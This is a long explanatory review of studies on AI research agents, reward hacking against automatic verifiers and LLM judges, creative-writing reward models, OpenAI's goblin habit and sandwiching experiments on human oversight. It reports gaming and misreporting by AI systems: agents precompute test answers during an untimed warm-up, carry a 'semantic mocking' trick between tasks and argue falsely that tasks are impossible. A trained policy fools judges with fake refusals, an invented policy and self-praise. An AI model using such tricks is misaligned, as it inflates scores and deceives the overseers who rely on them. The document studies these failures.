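Three of the five questions came from recent machine learning papers whose findings the developers withheld. Before any runs, the developers divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 claims. A model later judged whether the Station's report stated each claim and supported it with evidence. An author of the planning paper checked 66 of these judgements and agreed with 64. For comparison, two other research systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, got the same questions and about as much time for experiments, or more.

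| Question | Claims the Station rediscovered | Best result from the other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Does a network trained by reinforcement learning to solve box-pushing puzzles form internal plans? | 75.8% | 19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure that helps predict or generate text? | 70.4% | 37.0% |
| How do recurrent neural networks represent time when they have to remember inputs? | 41.9% | 11.1% |

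On the puzzle question, the agents found where the network represents its future moves, and they recovered about 60% of the claims about how altering those representations changes its plans. They missed the finding that it plans both forward from the boxes and backward from their targets. On the question about time, they often tried to improve the networks' memory instead of explaining how the networks forget. They could measure progress on memory with a number, so this looks like the streetlight effect, although Du and Chung consider the work scientifically valuable.

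Some of the models may have seen the puzzle paper in training, because it came out in April 2025 and their knowledge cutoffs run as late as January 2026. But a remembered claim earned credit only if the report supported it with experiments.

A test of rediscovery also gives no credit for a better question than the one in the paper. To check for this, the developers asked one of the puzzle paper's authors to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside its findings. The author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details. This is one person's opinion of alternatives to their own work, and Chung is also a co-author of that paper. Even so, it suggests that when these agents proposed something outside the paper's findings, it usually wasn't better.

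The other two questions had no withheld answer. One was about subliminal learning, in which one model's preference, such as for cats, passes to a second model trained on lists of numbers the first one generated. The agents trained the second model with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole network. They found that the preference transferred best with a medium-sized add-on. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern, but in a later analysis it disappeared with enough data and a learning rate tuned to each size. The agents also found that a large add-on works if it is confined to the network's early layers. The developers confirmed this result when they repeated the experiment with five animals. For cats, this setup raised the preference from 4.4% to 30.2%.

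The last question was about models that misread images. The agents halved the output of one component in a model's final two layers, and the model then answered 35 of 40 examples correctly, up from 28. On 1,000 other examples, the same change raised that model's accuracy only from 88.4% to 89.2%, while three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. The effect seems real, but the 40 examples gave a poor estimate of its size.

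### Shortcuts without a score

The Station's agents are not being trained during a run, so they earn no reward in the usual sense. They can still pursue proxies for progress, such as accepted papers and finished plans. One of the 11 prompts used in Meta Reflection tells them that Station agents have "often been observed" to hack rewards. Besides exploiting loopholes in a scoring program, its examples include:

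- taking shallow shortcuts instead of treating the problem as an open scientific question
- publishing trivial or flawed papers to appear productive
- writing endless diagnostic tools for minor problems
- using flawed arguments to claim that a problem is impossible, so that the work looks complete

Du and Chung report this in an instruction to the agents. Their account is useful because they watched many runs, but they don't count how often each behaviour occurred.

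Under the same prompt, the agent is supposed to consider what people intended when they set the task, what difference a solution would make, whether it has hacked its reward, and whether an expert would find its work valuable or dismiss it as trivial. It is then supposed to revise the standing instructions it keeps for itself.

The study did not measure whether this prompt helps. When the developers removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, the share of claims rediscovered on the puzzle question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. That comparison used three runs per condition on one question, and it can't separate the effect of the Supervisor from that of the reflections, or the effect of this prompt from that of the other ten. The system picks prompts at random. If all are equally likely, about eight of the 92 reflections the developers analysed would have used this one, and an agent that reflects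 three times has a 25% chance of receiving it.

They also report that after 71.7% of reflections, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their existing line of work, but the Supervisor was already keeping them on it. Longer runs did little to improve the results either. The Station had rediscovered an average of 61.2% of claims after 100 ticks and 62.7% after 300.

The clearest sign that reflection can help comes from one case. An agent working on the puzzle question had built a method for studying how the network tracks walls and corridors, which never move and have little to do with planning. The agent recognised this during a reflection and then applied the method to the boxes, whose moves the network has to plan.

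### Scoring every step of a long task

In *Beyond Final Scores*, an August 2026 evaluation, Li, Yang and colleagues counted shortcuts on scored tasks. They gave seven models 36 long AI research and engineering tasks, such as training a model or making a program faster. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor starting solution and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. An automatic verifier scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting solution and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

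The agents saved a version of their work in every round, so the researchers could score each round and see where progress came from. They calculated three measures. Solution framing shows how soon an agent finds a good direction. If hᵢ is the best score up to round i, then

framing = ⅓ · (mean of h₁ to h₅ + mean of h₆ to h₁₀ + mean of h₁₁ to h₂₀)

An agent that scores 0.8 in the first round and never improves gets 0.8. One that stays at 0.2 for ten rounds and then reaches 0.8 gets 0.4, although it finishes with the same score. Execution is the share of rounds that produced a working result, with deductions for failed builds. Feedback control combines how much of its best score the agent kept until the end with how fully and quickly it recovered from setbacks. Before deductions for extra attempts, an agent earns full recovery credit if it regains a whole loss in one round and half credit if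 it takes two.

The models differed little in execution, from 0.88 to 0.97, and more in framing, from 0.47 to 0.61. However, all three measures depend on the verifier, so an agent that fools it in the first round gets an excellent score for framing.

Li and colleagues also tested how much an agent's next step depends on what it has already learned. Around the middle of a run, they made a copy of the agent that kept the current solution but lost its memory and notes, then compared the next version each produced. Keeping the memory raised the average scores of six of the seven models by 0.04 to 0.15 points, but it could also make results worse. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and dropped it. It stayed with a weaker method, while the copy without that memory tried the strong algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original.

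The researchers looked for new ideas in the best of each model's three solutions to each task, 252 in all. They had Claude Opus 4.8 sort these solutions into eight categories. The largest, with 111 solutions, combined several established techniques. Sixteen solutions, or 6.3%, exploited the evaluator, and only three, or 1.2%, were novel approaches. In one task, agents had to calculate quickly how many edits separate the two strings in each of a million pairs. One agent worked out how the test program generated the pairs, calculated every answer during the untimed warm-up, and then got full marks by looking the answers up.

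Such tricks can also spread between tasks. In a separate test, agents wrote down lessons from one task to use on others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". On a later task, it stored an answer during the warm-up and returned it once timing began, which raised its best score by 0.62 without making the calculation faster.

The five-to-one ratio of shortcuts to novel approaches is rough. People reviewed every candidate novel approach and kept only the clear cases, but did not review the shortcuts in the same way. Taking the best of three attempts also favours shortcuts, because they score well. Half of the 16 came from one model, GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues caution that their findings on novelty may not extend to more open-ended science.

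### When a different question is better

All three novel solutions came from seeing the task differently, not from using a new technique. For example, one agent that had to predict the next frame of a video treated the task as working out how the image moves. An overseer who rejected anything unexpected would have rejected these solutions, as well as Move 37.

The earlier version of the Station produced a similar case. The task was to predict the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish brain. After several failed attempts, an agent asked whether the problem was the form of the data rather than the design of the network. This led the agents to represent the activity as a mix of frequencies. Chung and Du report that the resulting model had about 1% less error than the previous best, with fewer than half as many parameters, on test data the agents could not see. In mathematics, *Large-Scale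 Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that found new ways to represent the old problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The system improved the known lower bounds in 19 dimensions, and anyone can check the results.

In both cases the agents changed their approach but not the test, so it was easy to see that the change helped. The fish farm is harder to judge because it replaces the goal of a cure with a tool for finding one. That may well be the better goal, but fish data alone can't show whether it is. Researchers could take ten treatments that worked in killifish and ten that didn't, and test all 20 in human cells or in longer-lived animals. If the first ten did no better than the others, the fish would be a poor guide. Testing only the successes would not reveal this. Moskowitz recommends regular checks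 of this kind even while the proxy seems to be working. He also wants any proposed direction to make predictions that are easy to test and would show whether it is better than the old one.

The agent's reasons for dropping the original question are evidence too. The DeepSeek agent that gave up on an algorithm after one slow run had very little evidence for its decision. Another run of the same model, which Li and colleagues reproduce as an example, had much more. It had to choose up to 5,000 of 50,000 training examples to make a small model better at following instructions. An early choice scored 0.52 on 50 questions, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. The standard error was 0.07, so the difference could easily have been noise, but the agent spent six rounds trying to reproduce it. It then switched to the full set of 541 questions and found that nothing it had tried beat the untrained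 model. Training on just eight examples only matched the untrained model. The agent concluded that the fixed training settings were too aggressive.

The agent's argument that the task could not be done as set is reasonable, but it is not a proof. The agent tried different strategies over 15 rounds and proposed a cause that others could test by changing the settings, but it noted that it had never tried rewriting the examples.

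Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and an agent that decides this for itself can choose whichever goal is easiest to reach. Moskowitz would let a system propose new measures of success but have an outside authority decide any changes to its ultimate purpose. Domain experts can catch problems that statistical measures don't reveal. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes the non-profit institute's work with cancer researchers. Its AutoDiscovery system raised hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until the researchers contributed their knowledge.

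The Station instead relies on fixed rules, which are nearly opposite in its two versions. In the 2025 version, if the best score had not improved for a set period, such as 100 ticks, the system told all agents to abandon the leading method and start from something simpler. In the 2026 version, an agent that realises ten ticks into its commitment that its question is trivial must usually spend another 50 ticks on it. The Supervisor's instructions allow an early change only if the current direction is impossible to continue, so an agent that wants to change has a reason to argue that it is.

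## Stories and style trained on automatic scores

Developers can't check a story against facts, as they eventually can with an agent's answer to an open scientific question. Two good stories written from the same prompt may have nothing in common, so developers can't mark a model's story by comparing it with a correct one either.

Judgements of writing aren't arbitrary, though. *What is Good?* (2026) points out that editors, teachers and readers agree to a substantial degree about which writing is good. But it is hard to collect enough of their judgements for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every draft, because a single training run can produce more than a million drafts. Developers therefore use a language model as a judge, which reads each draft and gives it a mark or picks the better of two. Sometimes the judge works from a rubric, as it does for medical answers. Its score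 is a proxy for what readers would think.

### Judges trained to imitate a judge

Researchers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with a trusted source on a fixed set of answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that pass this check are also safe to train against. Their data covered many kinds of request, not only fiction.

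The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and treated its marks, from 0 to 9, as correct. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate those marks, then used the smaller judges' marks as the reward for training three other models, the policies. The reference judge also marked the policies' answers to 1,000 separate requests, but these marks were not used to train the policies. The reference judge stands in for human readers, and the small judge for the proxy a developer can afford. The researchers could measure the gap between the two judges' marks throughout training.

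Some of the small judges gave a mark straight away. Others, called reasoning judges, wrote out an analysis first. They learned to do this by copying the reference judge's written reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning. If the reference mark is s and the small judge predicts ŝ, its reward is

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

A prediction that is off by three marks earns 0.89, and one that is off by nine earns nothing.

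All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the top score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the reference judge rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster from a point between steps 700 and 1,000.

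The fixed test would not have predicted this difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 examples, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement on the fixed test | Policies' final result with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 4 billion parameters | 85.9 | High marks |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | High marks |
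| Reasoning, 4 billion, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. The two judges with 4 billion parameters were less than one point apart but had opposite effects. The fixed test contains only answers that ordinary models wrote. As the earlier bound on proxy errors implies, a judge that is accurate on those answers can be badly wrong once training has moved a policy away from them.

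### A refusal that scored 89.6%

The high scores also came from reward hacking. The researchers read the answers of one policy, trained from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked.

One request was for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model produced a refusal citing a platform policy, followed by a line announcing the end of its response. Below that line, it added a comment stating that the response had correctly refused and given a clear reason. It then printed the text of the supposed policy, which banned essays, personal development plans and, specifically, texts of 350 words, and added more praise for the refusal. The researchers inspected 100 answers and found the same strategy in all of them.

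Early trials had produced attempts to manipulate the judge, so the researchers had already included rules against them in the reference judge's instructions. They then rewrote the instructions to target this particular trick, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the creative writing section, the policy scored 89.6%, meaning that GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about nine times in ten. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute the policy's score to the same strategy, but the full example they print is the essay request, so it doesn't show how the policy handled a request for a story. Policies trained from two other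 small models scored lower on the benchmark.

Only the judges that had copied the reference judge's reasoning led to this result. A plausible explanation, which the study did not test, is that they also copied its errors. If a small judge makes errors that the reference judge doesn't, a policy trained against it learns tricks that raise only the small judge's scores, and the reference judge's scores expose them. But if both judges make the same errors, the policy can learn tricks that raise both judges' scores, so the scores don't reveal the problem.

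Asking the judge to compare two answers instead of scoring one did not help. A policy trained this way scored 90.8% on creative writing. Its answers contained false signs that the text had ended and added requirements the user had never stated, which the policy's answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's.

The essay refusal is an easily recognisable solution in the sense used earlier. Anyone who asked for 350 words about habits and got a refusal citing an invented policy would know at once, without literary judgement, that the answer was unacceptable. The researchers found the problem by reading answers, after two strong judge models had missed it.

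### Odd sentences from GPT-5

Liu and colleagues built their policy for an experiment, but Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, argued in August 2025 that something similar had already happened to a commercial product. He found that the literary prose of GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, often sounded like serious fiction but made no sense. He concluded that GPT-5 had learned to write text that other language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent.

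Heilig tested the judging half of this idea again on later models, as The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports. He wrote three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere, technical jargon and other kinds of wording, and repeatedly asked GPT models to rate their literary quality out of 10. The most extreme versions were close to meaningless, but the models gave a high rating to one that included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found that models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently preferred nonsense, even with reasoning turned on.

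GPT models also began to describe some of Heilig's test phrases from August as a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI noticed his work and adjusted the model to recognise the phrases. If so, a low rating for one of them is now weak evidence about the model's taste, and anyone who repeats the test needs new nonsense phrases.

Heilig's explanation for GPT-5's prose is that judge models give this kind of writing high scores and that OpenAI used such judges to train GPT-5 to write. There is good evidence for the first claim, some of it older than GPT-5. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) compared how models and people rated statements that sound deep but mean nothing. On a scale with a midpoint of 3, the models' average was 3.70 and people's was 2.56. The second claim is still a hypothesis, because Heilig inferred it from what GPT-5 writes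 and how it rates text, and we can't tell from either which rewards OpenAI used.

The same sentences could have other explanations. In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a user on OpenAI's forum complains of "borderline nonsensical" sentences in GPT-5's stories, such as one about a courier who winks "like delivery guys do when they pretend they know your whole life". The user blames temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. If it is too high, the model keeps picking strange words and continuing from them. Another possibility is that GPT-5 writes the kind of prose it rates highly because it learned both writing and judging from the same training text. In that case, it would write this way even if no judge had ever scored its fiction.

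Neglect is another possible explanation. *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay by someone who trains language models, argues that developers optimise style less than other qualities because it is hard to measure. It also says that the people who create training data are often paid per item, which discourages rich writing that takes time to read. Neglect explains bland prose well, but it is a weaker explanation for ornate nonsense, which looks more like the result of optimising something too hard.

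To narrow this down, researchers could write plain versions of GPT-5's oddest sentences and have readers and judge models choose between the two without knowing which is which. They could also generate new stories at a lower temperature. If the oddness disappeared, the forum user would probably be right. If it remained, and the judge models chose the odd sentences while readers chose the plain ones, Heilig's hypothesis would look stronger. A shared taste would still be a possible explanation, which only OpenAI's training records could rule out.

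Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, quoted in The Star, doubts that people are so different, since every kind of intelligence has blind spots. That is fair in general, but the people in the 2023 study did rate empty statements below the midpoint. Shevlin also sees a practical risk where people rarely check AI's work, such as at academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

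Judge models can detect some differences in quality. *What is Good?* deliberately damaged particular features of five canonical passages, and damaging several features at once lowered a judge model's scores much more than damaging any one. The passages may have been in the judge's training data, though. A judge can also mark down damaged passages and still overrate nonsense, so a developer who tested it only on damaged passages would trust it too much.

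#### Later models and human readers

More recent models can write a convincing page. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, the New York Times published a quiz in which readers chose between passages by famous authors and versions by Claude Opus 4.5. Readers split evenly between the model's passage and an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's novel *Blood Meridian*. But the model had seen each excerpt before writing its own version, so the original author had already chosen the subject and events. In March 2026, *Human Perception at a Red Light* described an informal test in which GPT-5.4 Pro rewrote a weak poem. The new versions were better, but the gains were mostly local.

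In controlled studies, people often rate AI-generated works above human ones, yet the same works can seem generic and hollow. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) suggest that this is because the way developers train language models makes them systematically produce kitsch. In their experiment, readers found AI-generated stories kitschier than human ones once the researchers controlled for what each reader meant by "kitsch". If this is right, replacing judge models with people would not be enough, because a reader who gives one quick rating may reward the same easy effects.

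Readers and judge models are also influenced by who they think wrote a text. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 AI models judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and by GPT-4. Both groups favoured writing presented as human. A fair comparison therefore has to hide who wrote each passage.

### How often judges agree with readers

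*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) measured how good judges are on ordinary stories, which examples of their failures don't show. The stories came from a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as the readers' choice.

Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner had appeared later. They also dropped pairs with nearly equal votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

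The best general-purpose model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the readers' choice 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two kinds of judge trained on the older pairs reached 78%. So readers' preferences contain a pattern that a model can learn.

Training a judge to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. Reasoning had helped in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the goal was to match the opinion of another reasoning model. This judge had to match the opinion of readers, who may like a story for reasons that are hard to put into words.

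A judge used in training has to score stories written by a model, not by people on Reddit. To test how well their judges do this, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories per prompt for 40 prompts. Their best judge ranked the stories, and 46 people compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked one for each prompt. They chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

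The researchers present this result as support for their judge, but it is much closer to the 50% expected by chance than to 78%, even though the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. The result is also uncertain, because 40 pairs with 10 to 13 readers each gave only about 400 to 520 choices, and so a margin of error of at least four points. Perhaps what the judge learned from human stories doesn't carry over to AI-generated ones. Or perhaps the 64 stories were so alike that readers disagreed with each other, in which case no judge could have done much better.

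A further check suggests that at least some of the problem lies with the judge. It scored between 47% and 54% on four existing tests of writing quality and 67% on a fifth. These tests consist largely of edited AI drafts, so a developer who used the judge to reward a model's stories would be relying on it for the kind of writing it assesses poorly.

Votes are also a proxy for quality. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes depend on humour, timing and the author's reputation. They read 50 of the pairs and noticed that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. One 50-word story describes a singer bowing to thunderous applause, then reveals that she is in the shower. Such a twist works well once, but a model trained on these votes would probably put one in every story.

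### Changing the criteria during training

If a fixed judge is easy to exploit, a developer can keep changing its criteria. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that this keeps improving a model's stories for more than 1,000 training steps, whereas methods with a fixed rubric usually stall within a few hundred.

Their approach depends on a model being better at judging stories than at writing them. To check this, they had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair and pick the overall winner. GPT-5.2 judged these winners better than stories the model had written in a single try, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. Picking from more candidates seems to have improved the stories, at least by another model's standards, whereas in the earlier example it made hidden flaws more likely.

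Training uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories, and the judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot is clear. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally:

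reward = ½ · (score on the newest criterion) + ½ · (average score on the earlier ones)

A story that beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion and three of the seven on each earlier criterion gets a reward of 0.57.

The interval of 100 steps comes from a separate experiment. When the researchers trained models on one criterion alone, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point changes the target before the model has had long to exploit the old one.

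With a fixed rubric and ordinary marks, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve. On FictionBench, a set of writing prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the resulting model beat the untrained one 57.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the model trained with changing criteria.

Judge models had also rated highly the policy that refused to write essays, so the human evaluation matters more. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had chosen independently with the same overall preference, they would have agreed on about 38%, so they were responding to real differences between the stories.

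The fixed rubric also made the model's writing more uniform. The researchers used entropy to measure the variety of its word choices, as Wen and colleagues did for their agents' ideas. Entropy fell to 73% of its starting value with the fixed rubric, but only to 93% with changing criteria. With the fixed rubric, the model also repeated phrases more often and put non-English words into a few stories.

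It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from changing the criteria. Comparing stories in pairs using all the criteria from the start gave a win rate of 69.6% on FictionBench, not far below the 73.9% from changing them. On a second benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the two methods scored 68.2% and 69.3%. Three random orders of the same criteria gave win rates of 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1% on that benchmark, so the choice of order made more difference than using a sequence. The stronger evidence for changing the criteria is that the writing stays varied.

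The comparison was also with a small model. After training, Qwen3-4B beat the untrained 14-billion-parameter version 27.9% of the time, up from 1.8%, a large gain, but the bigger model still wrote the preferred story in most cases. Results from the same judge could also differ with the scoring method. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but when it marked stories against a rubric, the average score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0.

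Motwani and colleagues argue that comparisons are harder to exploit than marks because the policy has to beat its own latest stories, which keep improving. But Liu and colleagues' policy learned to cheat in comparisons too, so this isn't sufficient protection. The two studies used different models, judges and instructions, so we can't tell from them why one policy learned to write better and the other to cheat. The policy that cheated had a win rate of about 90% with other models, compared with 73.9% for the other policy, so it would look like the better writer if win rates were the only evidence.

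### OpenAI's goblins

Someone who reads a policy's answers can easily notice that it refuses to write, but is much less likely to notice a habit that does no harm in any single answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed such a habit, filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

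Mentions of creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that they were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions were to be a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

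The instructions partly explain this, since mentioning a goblin is playful. But the habit was growing from one model to the next, so the company suspected its training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin. The designers had wanted to encourage playfulness, but the reward had come to favour particular words that often go with it.

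The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but the habit did not stay there. As creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can spread such a habit:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these contain a goblin.
2. Reinforcement learning makes goblins more common in the model's answers.
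3. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for the next round of training.
4. The model learns from the examples to mention goblins more readily, including in other contexts.

A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many with goblins and gremlins, and then others with different creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The evidence that the reward caused the goblins is good but indirect. The company compared answers and followed trends during training, but its account doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared.

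OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy option. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning them, which suppresses the habit without removing it. The account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the fix.

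#### Why readers missed the pattern

People who saw a single goblin weren't wrong to accept it, since one "little goblin" in an answer "could be harmless, even charming", as OpenAI puts it. The problem was how often goblins appeared, which nobody could see from one answer.

As an invented example, if one answer in 1,000 mentioned a goblin before the change, a 175% rise would bring that to 2.75 in 1,000. Someone reading 200 answers would have had an 18% chance of seeing at least one goblin before the change and a 42% chance after it. Most readers would still see none, and those who saw one would have no reason to suspect a trend. Across a million answers, the count would rise from 1,000 to 2,750, which would be easy to notice. Users who had chosen the Nerdy personality saw far more goblins, but they had asked for a playful style and could reasonably take the goblins as part of it.

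The reward had the same limitation as the readers, because it scored one answer at a time. If a goblin adds a small bonus b to an answer's score, and a share p of answers contain one, the average score rises by b × p, which is highest when every answer has a goblin. The thousandth goblin adds as much to the score as the first, although a regular user would have tired of them long before. The same is true of a judge that gives higher scores to twist endings. Penalising repetition would require looking at many answers together, as some methods for producing varied writing do.

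The overseer's task here resembles the one in the hospital case, where each patient on the list looked like a reasonable choice and the problem appeared only across thousands of them. Counting is easy once someone knows what to count. The count of goblins began because one researcher had happened to notice a few, and the raccoons and pigeons were found only in a later search. Comparing the frequency of every word between one model and the next would not depend on such luck, but it would produce a long list of changes, most of them probably harmless, and someone would have to read examples to find the ones that mattered. OpenAI had to do this with its list of creatures, and found that most uses of "frog" referred to actual frogs.

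## Experiments on what human evaluators can judge

Researchers can test which AI answers people can judge by varying who judges, how long they have and what help they get, as long as somebody knows the correct answer. Some judgments take no expertise, such as whether the word "frog" refers to an actual frog. But someone can read an answer about surgery or contract law carefully and still not know whether it is right.

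### Sandwiching

One common design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than non-experts, who can't judge the answers reliably, but less capable than experts, who can. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model by any method that doesn't use experts' help or anything experts have written. The experts assess the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

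The non-experts are in much the same position as people supervising a system that outperforms everyone, except that someone can check the non-experts' results. If they do well alone, they were already able to evaluate the task. If they do well only with help, the help has extended what they can evaluate. If they still fall short of the experts even with help, they have reached their limit with that kind of help. A simple measure of how much the help extended that limit is how much of the gap between unassisted non-experts and experts it closed, which is the same calculation as the PGR in weak-to-strong training.

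These experiments need tasks with known answers, because help can change people's minds and make them more confident without making them more accurate. The experiments can therefore only test tasks that somebody can already judge, and applying their results to problems that no expert can judge is an extrapolation.

### People with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first demonstration. Scalable oversight means methods that help people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided. The paper used the simplest possible method, which was to have people chat with the model.

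The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU questions come largely from practice exams, up to professional level. QuALITY questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words. These stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. The assistant had 52 billion parameters and often made mistakes.

| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
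|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Chatting with the model closed about 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. However, only four people worked on each task, and they saw the correct answer after every question, which made the experiment easier than real oversight. The researchers also left out a fifth person from each group. These two people had scored 84% and 89% without the model. Leaving them out fits the experiment's design, since they did not need the model, but it makes cases where the model's help is useless harder to observe.

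Assistance also raised people's confidence, from 54% to 80% on MMLU. When the confidence of the group's combined vote was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, the vote was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

It is also unclear how much judging the participants did. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that people were less likely to answer correctly when the conversation went beyond one turn. This suggests that participants simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

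An invented example shows how well this strategy can do. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person defers to the model on every question they don't know, they get 40% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%. These figures are close to the real ones, even though the person in the example never evaluates an argument. The advantage would disappear if the model already knew everything the person knew.

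The strategy doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY, where participants had a better way to check. They asked the assistant for a quotation containing the answer, or picked an unusual word from its reply, and searched the story for it.

### An adviser who is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on questions they knew little about, in contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. The model was right on 75% of questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time.

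In the first experiment, 192 people questioned the model for as long as they wanted. Their accuracy rose from roughly 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's, so they would have done better to accept everything it said. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly change their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong.

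That matters more than you would think from overall accuracy alone. An overseer who accepts every answer from this model is right 75% of the time but catches none of its errors. One who catches half of the errors but wrongly rejects a sixth of the correct answers is also right 75% of the time, and is far more useful when a missed error would have serious consequences.

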